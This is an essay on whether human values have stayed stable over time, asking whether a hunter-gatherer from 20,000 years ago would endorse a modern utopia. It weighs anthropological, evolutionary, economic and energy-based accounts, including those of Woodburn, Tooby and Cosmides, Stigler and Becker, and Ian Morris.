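# Would hunter-gatherers be at home in a modern utopia? The stability of human values over long periods

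## The question, and what can be known about hunter-gatherer values

The question is whether human values are stable, so that people who lived thousands of years apart, in very different societies, cared about the same things. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to design a good future. A modern utopia here means a future that people today would design if technology and wealth set few limits. It would depend on their values, which might be peculiar to rich countries in the last century or two. Hunter-gatherers, who live mainly from wild plants and animals, are a hard test because few ways of life are further from the designers' own and because everyone once lived that way.

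Would a woman from a band of about 20,000 years ago be at home in a future with no hunger or disease, where people live for centuries? Suppose she has buried two children and gone hungry most winters. She might have lived somewhere like Ohalo II, a camp in Israel where people were already cultivating plants 23,000 years ago, according to *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki 2022).

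### Three senses of "at home"

Saying that a hunter-gatherer would be "at home" in a modern utopia could mean that she would enjoy living there, with good food, no more knee pain and plenty of laughter. It could also mean that she would choose to live there before arriving, given a fair description and the freedom to refuse, or that she would judge it a good society once she saw how it worked.

Whether a hunter-gatherer would choose to move to a utopia, whether she would be happy there, and whether she would approve of it can easily have different answers. She might refuse to leave her sister and her dead, yet be happy within a month if someone took her by force. She might love the food and the medicine but despise the inhabitants for letting an old man eat alone. She might also admire the place but be miserable there because nobody speaks her language and her skills are of no use.

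Each kind of evidence can mislead. If a hunter-gatherer enjoys living in the utopia, she may only have got used to it, as people also do with bad places. If she chooses it beforehand, her choice is only as good as the description she was given, and it is hard to see how anyone would describe a life of three hundred years to her. Her judgement of the utopia depends on when she is asked. After thirty years she may approve of it by standards she picked up there, so asking her then is not so different from asking the designers.

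### Values, preferences and how they change

A preference is a ranking of options, shown by what someone chooses or would choose, such as tea over coffee at breakfast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, in that they belong to someone, and comparative, in that they set one thing against another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices alone, without reference to anyone's mind. Economists have largely not followed him, and his proposal would be little help with ancient people anyway, because nobody offered them the options in question.

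Values are more general and last longer. A value is something a person cares about and uses to judge lives, acts or societies. Someone who values honesty hands back the extra change and thinks less of a friend who pads his expenses. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Schwartz (2022) says that values, by definition, apply across situations, are tied to feelings and are ranked by importance. The ranking matters because most of what people do bears on several values at once, and how a person ranks them determines which one prevails.

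People value some things for their own sake (final value) and others for what they bring (instrumental value). A man may want money so that he can buy a house, but want his daughter's company for its own sake. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing this distinction with the one between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from elsewhere. Something can matter for its own sake because of its history, and *A Distinction in Value* (1999) lists Korsgaard among several philosophers who hold that such cases exist. If the visitor cares about a particular spring because her grandmother drank from it, an identical spring in the utopia will not replace it for her.

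Values also change. LessWrong's *value drift* page uses the term broadly, for changes in values or goals over time, often unintended. Here it is more useful to limit the term to changes in what people value that don't come from learning facts or reasoning better. Suppose a law student who means to defend the poor takes a corporate job to pay off her loans, and ten years later she no longer cares about the poor, though she has learned nothing that counts against her old aim. Her values have drifted in this narrower sense, which would not be the case if she had studied the courts and concluded that she could help more people by other means.

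Endorsement, finally, means judging a way of life good on reflection, not just enjoying it or getting used to it. Plenty of smokers enjoy every cigarette but would not endorse a life of smoking. Endorsement is the sense of "at home" that matters most when asking whether a utopia is good by the visitor's own standards, and it is also the hardest to find evidence for.

### Who hunter-gatherers were and are

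The economist Gowdy (2021), in *Hunter Gatherers and the Crisis of Civilization*, borrows a definition of hunter-gatherers as people who do not directly control the reproduction of the species they eat. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000 years and farming for about 10,000, so everyone was a hunter-gatherer for roughly 97% of the species' history.

James Woodburn drew the distinction that most later work starts from. Woodburn was an anthropologist who spent almost three years with the Hadza of Tanzania, according to ASA's *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*, an obituary. In the passages of his 1982 essay that appear in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, he divides hunter-gatherers by the time between work and food. In an immediate-return society people eat what they get that day or over the next few days. They store little, and they use tools that anyone can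 make or replace. In a delayed-return society people hold rights over assets that pay off later. Woodburn lists four kinds:

- boats, nets, weirs, beehives and other costly equipment;
- processed or stored food;
- wild herds and plants that people have tended;
- men's rights to give their female kin in marriage.

All ordinary farming is delayed-return too. Someone who works in spring for food in autumn needs other people to help at busy times and to respect and defend his claim in the months between. He therefore has to enter binding commitments, which make him dependent on others. A Hadza man, by contrast, can leave camp at any time and lose nothing. Woodburn thought this freedom, together with sharing and every man's access to lethal weapons, kept differences of wealth, power and rank from taking hold. He made this claim only about adult men. Relations between men and women varied more,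 though he thought women had far more independence than is usual in delayed-return societies.

Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, tested part of this account on 666 passages of ethnography about four African hunter-gatherer groups. The one group nearer the delayed-return end had fewer ways of restraining people who acted superior, as Woodburn would expect. But Thomson and colleagues favour a continuum over two categories, since some peoples who share food freely still control land or the marriages of their kin. They began with a worldwide search, and the first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality, though their search terms, which concerned status and stratification, may have skewed the result. They then turned to Africa because its hunter-gatherers were among the most consistently egalitarian, which suggests that the familiar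 image of the egalitarian band owes much to African groups.

That image took its modern form at a 1966 symposium called Man the Hunter, whose organisers assumed that hunter-gatherers "live in small groups" and "move around a lot". Later researchers developed it into what Singh and Glowacki call the nomadic-egalitarian model, in which everyone lived in mobile bands of a few dozen people, with few possessions and no masters, until about 12,000 years ago.

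Some hunter-gatherers had hereditary rulers or kept slaves. When the Spanish met the Calusa of southern Florida in the 1500s, the Calusa lived mainly by fishing, in 50 to 60 villages under a hereditary ruler who collected tribute and supported full-time soldiers and priests. In *The Dawn of Everything*, David Graeber and David Wengrow estimate that hereditary slaves made up as much as a quarter of the population in settlements of fishing peoples on the Northwest Coast of North America, while the Yurok just to the south rarely kept slaves and admired self-denial. Graeber and Wengrow describe the world before farming as "a carnival parade of political forms".

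Graeber and Wengrow think people chose these arrangements consciously. Their earlier paper, *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, argues that Ice Age hunter-gatherers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. *Your Book Review* (2022), an anonymous essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds much of the book's evidence convincing but complains that Graeber and Wengrow's hopes for radical politics today bias their reading of the past.

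Singh and Glowacki accept the variety and explain it mostly by food. They argue that people settle where wild food is dense, rich and predictable. Large settled groups need someone to keep order, and fighting over good fishing spots gives war leaders a chance to gain power. Whoever controls such a spot can also exploit the people around it, up to the point where they would do better by leaving. The two explanations have different implications for values. If people chose their politics freely, neighbours with similar livelihoods could want quite different things, but if the food supply mostly determined their politics, their values may simply have followed.

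A kind of society can occupy little of the land and still include a good share of the people. Singh and Glowacki illustrate this with 500 imaginary patches of land of equal size. In 499 of them, people live as sparsely as the Ju/'hoansi (also known as the !Kung) of the Kalahari, at 10 to 16 per 100 square kilometres. The remaining patch is as crowded as the densest foraging districts of New Guinea, at 2,500 per 100 square kilometres. That one patch holds about a quarter of all the people, or a third if the others have the lower Kalahari density. Because the patches are imaginary, the calculation does not estimate how many people actually lived in rich places.

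Whether a hunter-gatherer would be at home in a modern utopia depends a great deal on which society they came from and their rank in it. For example, a slave from a fishing town and the chief who owned her would probably not want the same utopia.

### What the evidence can bear

Because nobody can interview prehistoric hunter-gatherers, writers infer their values from archaeology, from recent hunter-gatherers, and from the psychology that people today have inherited.

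Archaeology provides the only direct evidence of ancient hunter-gatherers, and values leave almost no physical trace. At Sungir in Russia and several other European sites, Ice Age people buried some of their dead, many of them children, with ivory objects and pierced deer teeth that took skill and many hours to make. These burials look like signs of inherited rank, though archaeologists still disagree about this, and we cannot tell from a grave whether the mourners thought rank was right. Evidence is also missing where it would matter most. The sea is now 120 metres higher than at the peak of the last ice age, so the old coasts, where large settled groups were most likely, are under water. Far fewer archaeologists have worked in Africa than in Europe.

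Singh and Glowacki cite 27 sites in Africa from before 40,000 years ago where people lived off rich and reliable food, but the shells and fish bones are direct evidence only of diet. To infer hierarchy from diet, they rely on what recent foragers do in similar places, a milder form of the analogy they criticise in others. Their case is therefore stronger for the visitor's own period than for 100,000 years ago.

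Living hunter-gatherers are a far richer source, but they can be misleading. They are as distant in time from the Ice Age as everyone else, and they have histories of their own. Critics often say that farmers pushed them onto poor land. Two studies that used plant growth to measure land quality found no such difference, but they left out industrial societies, and with them the great river valleys. Their measure also included wood, which is not food.

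Contact with farmers and states is the more serious problem. By one estimate, the Mbuti of the Congo forest got 60% of their calories through exchange with farmers. The Penan of Borneo, whom outsiders once considered extremely primitive, seem to have roamed the forest in small groups partly to collect goods for Chinese traders. Even the Ju/'hoansi, the people most often used as stand-ins for Stone Age foragers, may have been less equal before herders and Tswana headmen moved into their territory in the 1920s. An observer writing in 1928 described hereditary leaders with "considerable influence", but an ethnographer in the 1950s found men who voiced the group's consent. Some of the equality that anthropologists admired could have arisen because outsiders had taken over the leaders' work.

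Gowdy makes about the strongest case on the other side. He argues that genetic and ethnographic research since the 1960s has confirmed the egalitarian picture, and he dismisses many supposed counterexamples as farmers, herders or people already absorbed into commercial society. Some of those exclusions are fair. But the genetic study he cites on the make-up of hunter-gatherer bands describes living bands, so it has the same problem. Counting only immediate-return societies as "ancestral" also settles a good part of the question through the choice of sample.

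Even a perfect record of who owned what would not fully show what people valued. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) find that supposedly equal societies are often unequal in seven areas of life, including leadership, gender and reproduction. They attribute the equality that does exist largely to people guarding their own food, standing and independence. People in a camp where everyone gets meat may love fairness, or they may be unwilling to let anyone else get ahead. Those two kinds of camp would react differently to a utopia with a benevolent ruler.

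The remaining source of evidence is inherited psychology. If we know the conditions in which human minds evolved, we can infer what people everywhere should still want. The best-known advocates of this reasoning, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, took those conditions to be small nomadic bands. If such bands were only one setting among many, the conclusions need redoing. Singh and Glowacki reason in the other direction, from present psychology to past societies. People seek dominance even where their neighbours punish it, and they favour strangers who wear the same colour of shirt as they do. Neither habit makes much sense if everyone's ancestors lived in tiny groups of equals. Singh and Glowacki may be right, but the desire for dominance could also be inherited from ape ancestors, whose societies had hierarchies. Dispositions also differ from values, since many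 people feel a desire to dominate and think it shameful.

### Three positions

The evidence is loose enough that informed writers have reached three different answers. Some hold that people in the distant past wanted roughly what people want now. We would expect this if, as Schwartz argues, basic values serve needs that all humans and all groups share. Others agree with Gowdy that values are "shaped by the way we make a living", so that a modern utopia would please its designers but few people who lived before them. The historian Ian Morris similarly ties values to the way a society gets its energy. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Staying Like Foragers* that modern values are mainly a return to those of foragers. If he is right, a hunter-gatherer would be more at home in a rich future than a medieval peasant would be.

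## The view that ancient and modern people want the same things

People who think human values are stable believe that a Kalahari hunter and a Toronto accountant want the same things, even though they spend their days pursuing them in different ways. Four separate arguments support this view, and someone who rejects one can still accept the others.

### A shared inheritance

The classic statement of this view is in the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). "Mankind are so much the same, in all times and places," he wrote, that we learn nothing new about human nature from history. He advised anyone who wanted to understand the Greeks and Romans to study the French and English, because ambition, avarice, vanity, friendship and public spirit had moved people since the world began. He added that if a traveller described a country where nobody felt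 greed or ambition and the only pleasures were friendship and generosity, we would call him a liar as readily as if he had reported dragons.

Hume thought that customs differed from place to place. In *A Dialogue* (1751), one speaker describes Greek habits that would appal an 18th-century gentleman, including the killing of infants. The other answers that the Rhine and the Rhône rise in the same mountains and are pulled by the same gravity, but one flows north and the other south because the ground slopes differently.

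Hume drew on histories and travellers' reports, but he could not explain why people should be so alike. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides offered an explanation in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They reason that, like an eye, a complex psychological adaptation has many parts, and building it takes many genes working together. Sexual reproduction shuffles those genes in every generation. If the genes for the parts varied a lot from person to person, most children would get an incomplete set and the adaptation would not work.

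Suppose a mechanism needs fifty genes, and a person has a 90% chance of carrying the working version of each. If the genes mix freely, the chance of having all fifty working versions is 0.9^50, or about one in 200. If the chance for each gene rises to 99%, about 60% of people have the full set. Natural selection can therefore build a reliable complex mechanism only by making the genes it needs almost universal.

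People can still differ in ways that don't need such coordination, such as how quickly they lose their temper. Tooby and Cosmides thought much of this variation protects against parasites, since a parasite adapted to one person's body chemistry will do worse in a neighbour with different chemistry. Men and women can differ in more complex ways because a genetic switch selects between two programmes that everyone carries. On this account, the few hundred generations since farming began are too few to produce a new complex mechanism, though simpler genetic changes have continued.

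*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains how inherited mechanisms could give people values, using an idea from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell. Natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries, but an animal that spits out anything bitter can reject the berry and survive. Campbell called this kind of internal substitute for natural selection a vicarious selector. Evolution has added many such selectors, and the later ones tend to deal with more abstract and distant matters. They never combine into a single score. Heylighen traces even much of our sense of beauty and fairness to instincts so old that we cannot say where we got them. He mainly aims to contrast living things with AI systems, which he thinks have no values of their own because they did not evolve to keep themselves alive. But if he is right about living things, a woman from 20,000 years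 ago would judge a utopia using much the same inherited mechanisms as its designers.

However, some of this shared equipment may exist to pick up values from other people. In *How Plastic Are Values?*, Robin Hanson relays evidence from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. One of Henrich's favourite examples is chili peppers, which contain a chemical that sets off a pain channel in mammals, yet about a quarter of the world's adults eat them regularly. Children come to like them gradually and without pressure, because they want to be like the people they admire. Henrich also describes experiments in which people who had watched someone report little pain from electric shocks had lower heart rates and reported less stress when they were shocked themselves.

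If culture can make people enjoy a burning mouth, it can presumably change what they think of slavery or solitude. The philosopher Daniel Little goes further in *Human cultures as self-creating systems* (2021), where he argues that human values are a "self-creation" in which each generation helps to decide what people ought to be and care about. Even a long list of customs found in every culture would not prove that all people want the same things. John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, points out that mammals share many features but belong to many species. There could likewise be distinct kinds of people within the human species.

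Defenders of the view can reply that learning needs a motive. Children who learn to like chilies already want, without being taught, to be like the people they admire. Henrich himself calls humans status seekers and thinks they pay special attention to food, sex, danger and broken rules. Tooby and Cosmides expected the same mechanism to produce different behaviour in different surroundings, much as Hume expected of his rivers. This reply preserves much of the view, but it works better for broad concerns than for particular judgements. It gives us reason to expect that the woman from 20,000 years ago would want her children to live and her neighbours to respect her, but it gives us much less idea whether she would think it right for a daughter to choose her own husband.

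### The same tastes in different circumstances

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion without drawing on biology. Their 1977 paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* takes its title from the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. They proposed that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which is that both will still be there next year and are "the same to all men". Most economists took the saying to mean that tastes vary and economics cannot explain why.

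To make this plausible they distinguished the things people buy from the things people ultimately want, which they called Z. Health, prestige and good company might all be examples. In their model everyone has the same utility function, which ranks combinations of these basic goods:

U = U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ)

Nobody can buy a basic good in a shop. Each household has to produce it:

Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ)

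Here X stands for market goods, t for time, S for skills and experience, and Y for everything else that matters, including how other people behave. People with identical tastes will do very different things if they have different skills or face different prices.

In a simple model of prestige, for example, the amount a person gets is skill multiplied by hours. A hunter who has tracked antelope since boyhood earns 3 units of prestige for each hour of hunting, and an accountant with a long training earns 3 units for each hour at the office. If both work four hours a day, each earns 12 units. In the model, both men love prestige and each has found the way to get it that takes him the least time, though an observer might conclude that one loves hunting and the other loves accounts.

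Now suppose the hunter moves to the accountant's city, where nobody needs his meat. He can earn at most 0.2 units of prestige an hour there, so a unit that used to take him twenty minutes takes five hours. He stops trying and spends his days eating and watching television. His relatives would say that the city had ruined his character. Stigler and Becker would say that prestige now took him fifteen times as long to earn and that he had responded as anyone would. His ten-year-old daughter learns accounting, because she has decades in which to use the skill.

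Stigler and Becker treated music the same way. People who listen to a lot of good music get better at listening, so they get more out of each hour and listen more. Stigler and Becker explained what looks like an acquired taste as an acquired skill. They also discussed fashion, which they saw as a way to gain social distinction. How much distinction a coat brings depends on what everyone else is wearing. A hunter's prestige similarly depends on his neighbours bringing home less. This is a problem for anyone designing a utopia, because no amount of wealth can give everyone above-average prestige.

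This model is hard to disprove because nobody can observe the basic goods directly. If a monk fasts and a banker feasts, we can always say that both are producing self-respect. Someone who comes to love music has changed what he cares about in the ordinary sense, even if we call his love a skill. Nora Ammann, who argues that human values are malleable, thinks we should look at how people reason about what to do and ask whether fixed or changing values explain it better. The model also assumes that the hunter values hunting only as a means to something else. If he values it for its own sake, a promotion at the bank will not replace it, however much his colleagues admire him.

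Stigler and Becker point out that "his tastes changed" can explain any behaviour, so economists who accept it stop looking for causes. If they look for changes in prices, incomes and skills instead, they often find them, and can then make testable predictions, such as that old people will take up new ways less readily than the young. But this is advice about how to do research, and tastes might still differ in cases where researchers find no other cause. In Stigler and Becker's model, a hunter and an accountant could have the same values despite everything they do differently. This doesn't establish that they do, and a word as broad as "prestige" may leave the claim without any content.

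### The distance between possible minds

People may also seem more alike if we compare them with minds that are not human. The researcher Ben Garfinkel set off a discussion of this on the Effective Altruism Forum when he wrote about the fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future. He doubted that humanity had ever had such control. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common and hierarchies stricter.

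One commenter asked Garfinkel whether he thought human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stood still. The commenter wrote that the values of humans 150,000 years ago did not seem all that different from ours "on some more absolute scale". The comparison also included "ems", the computer copies of human brains that Hanson imagines in his book *The Age of Em*.

An absolute scale might compare human values with those of other possible minds. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala writes that humans "inhabit a narrow region in a multidimensional space of possibilities". Other minds might have no separate selves, or might be able to edit their own desires. AI researchers often imagine a machine that wants nothing except more paperclips. Human sympathy may also be less inevitable than it feels. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that people wince at each other's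 pain partly because they use their own brains to imagine other people, a shortcut that works because everyone has the same kind of brain. An AI that starts out with a very different kind of mind cannot use this shortcut. Compared with the paperclip machine, an Ice Age woman who winces at a stranger's broken leg is very similar to a modern person.

The commenter later came across an essay by Hanson on value drift and concluded that Hanson agreed with Garfinkel, while Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with the commenter. Hanson argued that human culture is flexible enough to produce a very wide range of values, with no obvious limits. Garfinkel replied that he wouldn't say he agreed with the essay's main thesis. Christiano's remark seems to come from the discussion under the essay, where a critic took him to be claiming that people would converge on the same values if they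 had enough information and time to reflect. If that is what he meant, he was talking about extrapolated values, the ones people would hold after such reflection, and people could share those even if their current values are far apart. His view would then support the idea that the woman would come to approve of a utopia after a great deal of thought more than the idea that she already wants one.

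Garfinkel thought that values would "certainly not" drift arbitrarily far, but that farming had still led to a world that hunter-gatherers would have endorsed much less than their own. He didn't think a change in values had caused this. Farming did not spread because people had become keener on slavery or less worried about disease. Values did change, but largely in response to changes in technology and the economy. He roughly guessed that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. The researcher Guive Assadi discusses the same puzzle, how farming produced a world that few people would have chosen, in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*.

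Another commenter objected that vegetarianism has long been much more common in India than in southern China, where the climate and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel accepted that such cultural differences can matter a lot and last for centuries, but he thought that technology and economics explain more over very long periods.

His reply also helps the case for stable values. If competition can push people into a way of life that none of them would have chosen, a hunter-gatherer's horror at an early farming village is not evidence that the farmers had different values. The farmers may have disliked village life too, but stayed because there were too many of them to live by hunting, or because their neighbours would have taken the land.

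The harder problem for the argument is that small differences in values may matter a great deal in a utopia. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He starts from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, so that if someone with enormous power pursued a slightly wrong version of it, the result could be worthless. Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar brains and read the same blogs, but if each could remake the universe, the first would fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

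Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then split. It hardly matters which system a person follows in ordinary life, because everyone agrees that stealing from the poor is wrong. In this comparison, the systems would be far apart in a world where technology and wealth set few limits.

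Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would make a far better future than a paperclip machine would, and he suspects that we worry too much about small differences when we imagine a single person rearranging the galaxies. In another essay in the series, he offers the impression that Hanson may overestimate how much the values of the present-day world would horrify hunter-gatherers on reflection, even leaving aside its wealth. A utopia also need not push any single value to its limit, and differences between its designers and its visitors would matter less if it had room for several ways of life.

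Still, the absolute scale is probably wrong for this question. On a map of the galaxy, Norway and the Sahara are in the same place, but someone dressed for one will suffer in the other. The woman would live in one of the futures that people might actually build, and she could find some of those lovely and others unbearable.

### Drives that survived the move to cities

People in cities of ten million still make friends, fall in love and worry about what the neighbours think, which suggests that our inherited drives work not only in the conditions that produced them. City dwellers also take care not to get hurt, though they now watch for cars instead of leopards. Sotala mentions gossip, hospitality, jokes, mourning and music among the customs found all over the world, and observes that watching a story on television is much like hearing one by a campfire.

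Status is the most interesting case because people have to learn what brings it. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on LessWrong, argues that evolution did much better with status than with reproduction, since people use contraception and so evidently don't want as many descendants as possible. Status comes from money in some places and from military success or technical skill in others, yet people everywhere work out what their neighbours admire and pursue it. Some plan for decades in careers that have no counterpart in the Stone Age, which a simple reflex could not make them do. Heylighen likewise connects the pursuit of wealth, power and rank to the dominance hierarchies of animals that live in groups, and sees the same instinct in would-be Roman emperors and modern dictators.

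The post drew several objections, one of which it had already raised in a footnote. It may be defining "status" as whatever parts of an ancient drive happened to survive, in which case status survived by definition. One commenter complained that the idea explains everything after the fact. If a man spends the evening with his friends, he is improving his standing among them, and if he stays late at work, he is after a promotion. Others pointed to people who put enormous effort into video game characters for little real-world benefit.

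Someone replied that the idea does rule things out, because most of what a person could do on a given day would lower his status or leave it unchanged, and we can predict that he will choose one of the few things likely to raise it. That seems right, though the prediction is loose. Another commenter doubted that the brain contains any single idea of status. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner, without connecting the two. He might just find it pleasant to believe that people like him. The question matters a good deal for a theory of the brain but much less for the visitor to a utopia, who would want people to like her either way.

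Another suggestion in the comments was that modern life suits our desire for status because people built it that way. Schools, armies and companies all have ranks and ceremonies, which help motivate their members. So this desire may have shaped the modern environment rather than just survived in a foreign one. That is encouraging for a utopia, because its designers could also build it to suit our desires, with fewer constraints.

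But Sotala doubts that the drives would survive a utopia in which people could change their own minds. He cites a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except reproduce, and strands that dropped the useless parts copied themselves faster. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from about 4,500 units to 220. Sotala fears that human nature could similarly lose traits once technology removes the constraints that preserve them. People who moved to cities could not edit their desires, so the success of old drives in cities is a poor guide to what would happen if people could.

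As with the desire to dominate, people can share the desire for admiration and still disagree about whether anyone should seek it. One hunter-gatherer camp mocks a hunter who boasts about his kill, while a sales firm gives its top earner the corner office.

### What the view predicts for the visitor

If the view is right, the woman who buried two children would understand without explanation why it is good that children in the utopia live. She would want the food and the medicine, but also her sister nearby, friends who laugh at her jokes and something she does better than most people. If she were miserable, we should look first at her circumstances, such as a language she cannot speak and neighbours who have never heard of her grandmother. Her surviving children should settle in faster than she does. Bringing her whole band along should help her more than giving her a bigger house.

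Even if this view is right, people may want different utopias. Carlsmith points out that complete egoists each want things for themselves, so they can want the same kinds of things and still have different goals. Similarly, a slave in a fishing town and the chief who owns her may both want freedom, comfort and honour, and that is why they are in conflict.

The predictions are firmest about what the woman would enjoy, and fairly firm about what she would choose if she understood the offer. They are weakest about whether she would endorse the utopia, because people who want the same things for themselves may still disagree about how others should live. It would be strong evidence against the view if she learned the language, had her family around her and won her neighbours' respect, but still thought after ten years that the people in the utopia were living badly.

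## The view that values change with the way people live

On this view, the woman from 20,000 years ago would disagree with the designers of a utopia even if she had her sister beside her and spoke the language. She learned what to admire in a camp of hunter-gatherers, and people who live in other ways learn to admire other things. Writers who hold this view disagree about what happened to foragers' values when people took up farming. Ian Morris thinks that each way of getting food and fuel favours its own values, and that farmers' values replaced those of foragers. Robin Hanson thinks that farming societies only suppressed foragers' values, and that people return to them when they can afford to.

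### Energy and what people admire

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) tries to explain why moral opinion has reversed. Most people now approve of democracy and equality between the sexes, and disapprove of violence and great differences in wealth. From the time most people took up farming until about 1800, most thought the opposite. Morris attributes the reversal to energy, by which he means food, fuel and anything else that gives people heat or work.

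A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Any other energy people capture goes into cooking fires, clothes, houses, draught animals and machines. Morris estimates that foragers capture 4,000 to 8,000 kilocalories per person per day and farmers up to 30,000, according to the newspaper review reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. For users of fossil fuels, *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (Morris 2022) cites the geoscientist Earl Cook's estimate of 230,000 for North Americans in the 1970s, roughly 30 to 60 times the figure for foragers. Cook gave no sources, but Morris kept getting similar numbers when he gathered his own data on the last 16,000 years.

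The amount of energy available to a society limits the forms it can take. People who keep moving to follow game and ripening plants cannot maintain a royal court. Morris said in *#134*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2022), that nobody could have run the France of Louis XIV in the Kalahari Desert. Foragers who treated each other as equals did better than those who didn't, and in time came to think equality was right as well as useful.

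A review on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, lists the four subjects on which Morris compares attitudes. His conclusions look roughly like this:

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day (kcal) | 4,000–8,000 | up to 30,000 | about 230,000 (North America, 1970s) |
| Political inequality | bad | good | bad |
| Inequality of wealth | bad | good | acceptable within limits |
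| Inequality between the sexes | acceptable within limits | good | bad |
| Violence | sometimes acceptable | less acceptable | bad |

Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and falls again with fossil fuels, while tolerance of violence falls with both. Morris thinks 10% or more of forager adults died violently. He credits governments with most of the later decline in violence, because a ruler who wants taxes has good reason to stop his subjects from killing each other.

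In Morris's account, energy changes the advantages and disadvantages of each choice, somewhat as an environment does for animals, but it doesn't improve or corrupt anyone's character. People choose their customs, though, and can copy ideas from a neighbour or an enemy as easily as from a parent, so culture can change much faster than genes. Groups also compete, and a group with unhelpful customs may imitate its rivals or lose its land to them.

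Farming values may have spread mostly because foragers adopted them or mostly because farmers replaced foragers. Morris says that farmers had far more children than foragers, and that people in the British Isles today get only 10 to 20% of their DNA from the islands' pre-farming populations. If that is typical, a region's values could change completely even though few people there changed their minds. The spread of farming values would then not show that a forager would come to share them.

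### How farmers came to approve of kings and masters

According to Morris, farmers and foragers both prized fairness but meant different things by it. Foragers meant treating everyone alike, while farmers thought that people obviously differed and that it was fair to treat them accordingly. An Egyptian farmer could see that the pharaoh was immensely richer and more powerful than anyone he knew, so it seemed common sense to him that such a man must be a god.

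The kings, or at least their organisations, were useful too. Large farming societies needed irrigation, roads and ports, and those that built them from the top down outcompeted the others. Morris is not very clear about why this required kings who claimed to be divine. Smaller chiefs or councils might have managed the work just as well, and greedy rulers might have taken more power than it required.

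Morris explains slavery by the price of labour. A man with enough land to feed his family would rather farm it than work for someone else. Large landowners needed workers, but farming seldom produced enough surplus to pay wages that would tempt such men, so the landowners forced people to work. Writers then justified this. Aristotle, whom Morris considers one of the cleverest people who ever lived, thought that some people could fulfil their potential only under a master's orders.

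Morris explains the position of women first by the number of children they had. The average woman had slightly more than four live births in a foraging society and close to seven in a society with intensive farming. Settled life also brought more housework, such as threshing and grinding grain and keeping rats out of it. Women, who were pregnant or minding infants for most of their adult lives, did this work, while men took over the fields and public life. But where land was plentiful and people used hoes, as in much of Africa, women did nearly as much of the farm work as men.

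This last comparison is some of the better evidence for Morris because it shows attitudes and habits varying with the type of farming, not just with farming in general. He admits that nobody can observe the reasoning that led people to these arrangements. People with similar farms also lived differently. Athens and Sparta both depended on agriculture but differed greatly in their politics and in how men and women lived. Morris treats the thousand or more Greek city-states as experiments within the same material limits. Those limits must be fairly wide if they allowed for both Athens and Sparta.

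Societies that used fossil fuels then benefited from different habits. Factory owners could pay wages, so they had less use for forced labour, and a country that let women work outside the home had far more workers. In Britain, the people who were getting rich demanded a say in government, and giving them one proved profitable for the whole country. By the end of the 19th century, Morris says, a defender of slavery was starting to look like a crackpot. He does not think that industry made democracy inevitable. The Nazis and the Soviets thought that a high-energy society would work best under central control, and people had to find out whether that or democracy worked better.

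Some moral changes came too early to fit this account easily. In much of medieval Europe, slavery gave way to serfdom, and serfs slowly gained rights, centuries before the first steam-powered factories. The British campaign against the slave trade drew much of its force from religion. Someone also has to think of an idea and persuade others of it before it can prove useful. Morris can reply that reformers have existed in most centuries and that economic change determined when they succeeded, but this is hard to test with only one industrial revolution.

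Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Morris, raised another difficulty. If Australia stopped women from working today, it would become poorer, but nobody would invade it, so the pressure to adopt productive values seems weaker than it was among ancient farmers. Morris disagreed. He thinks competition seldom works through violence, even among animals, and that people notice when their neighbours live better than they do. That may explain why most countries eventually give up customs that make them poorer, but not how long a rich country could keep one.

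### The replies to Morris

Morris's book began as lectures at Princeton and includes replies by four commentators. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, sides with two of them, the classicist Richard Seaford and the historian of China Jonathan Spence, who both object to Morris's broad categories. Seaford argues that democratic Athens is too important an exception to count as a mere qualification. Spence complains of "a certain blandness" and the lack of any sense of what living in these societies was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood brings up horse-riding herders, who may have been the first people to make war on a large scale and who fit none of the three types very well.

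Morris answers that all scholars simplify, and should ask only how much a problem calls for. He thinks his framework covers perhaps 95% of everyone who has ever lived. That defence is reasonable for a question about the average attitudes of farmers over 10,000 years. But the visitors to a utopia would be particular people, and someone from a fishing town with slaves would not bring the attitudes listed for foragers.

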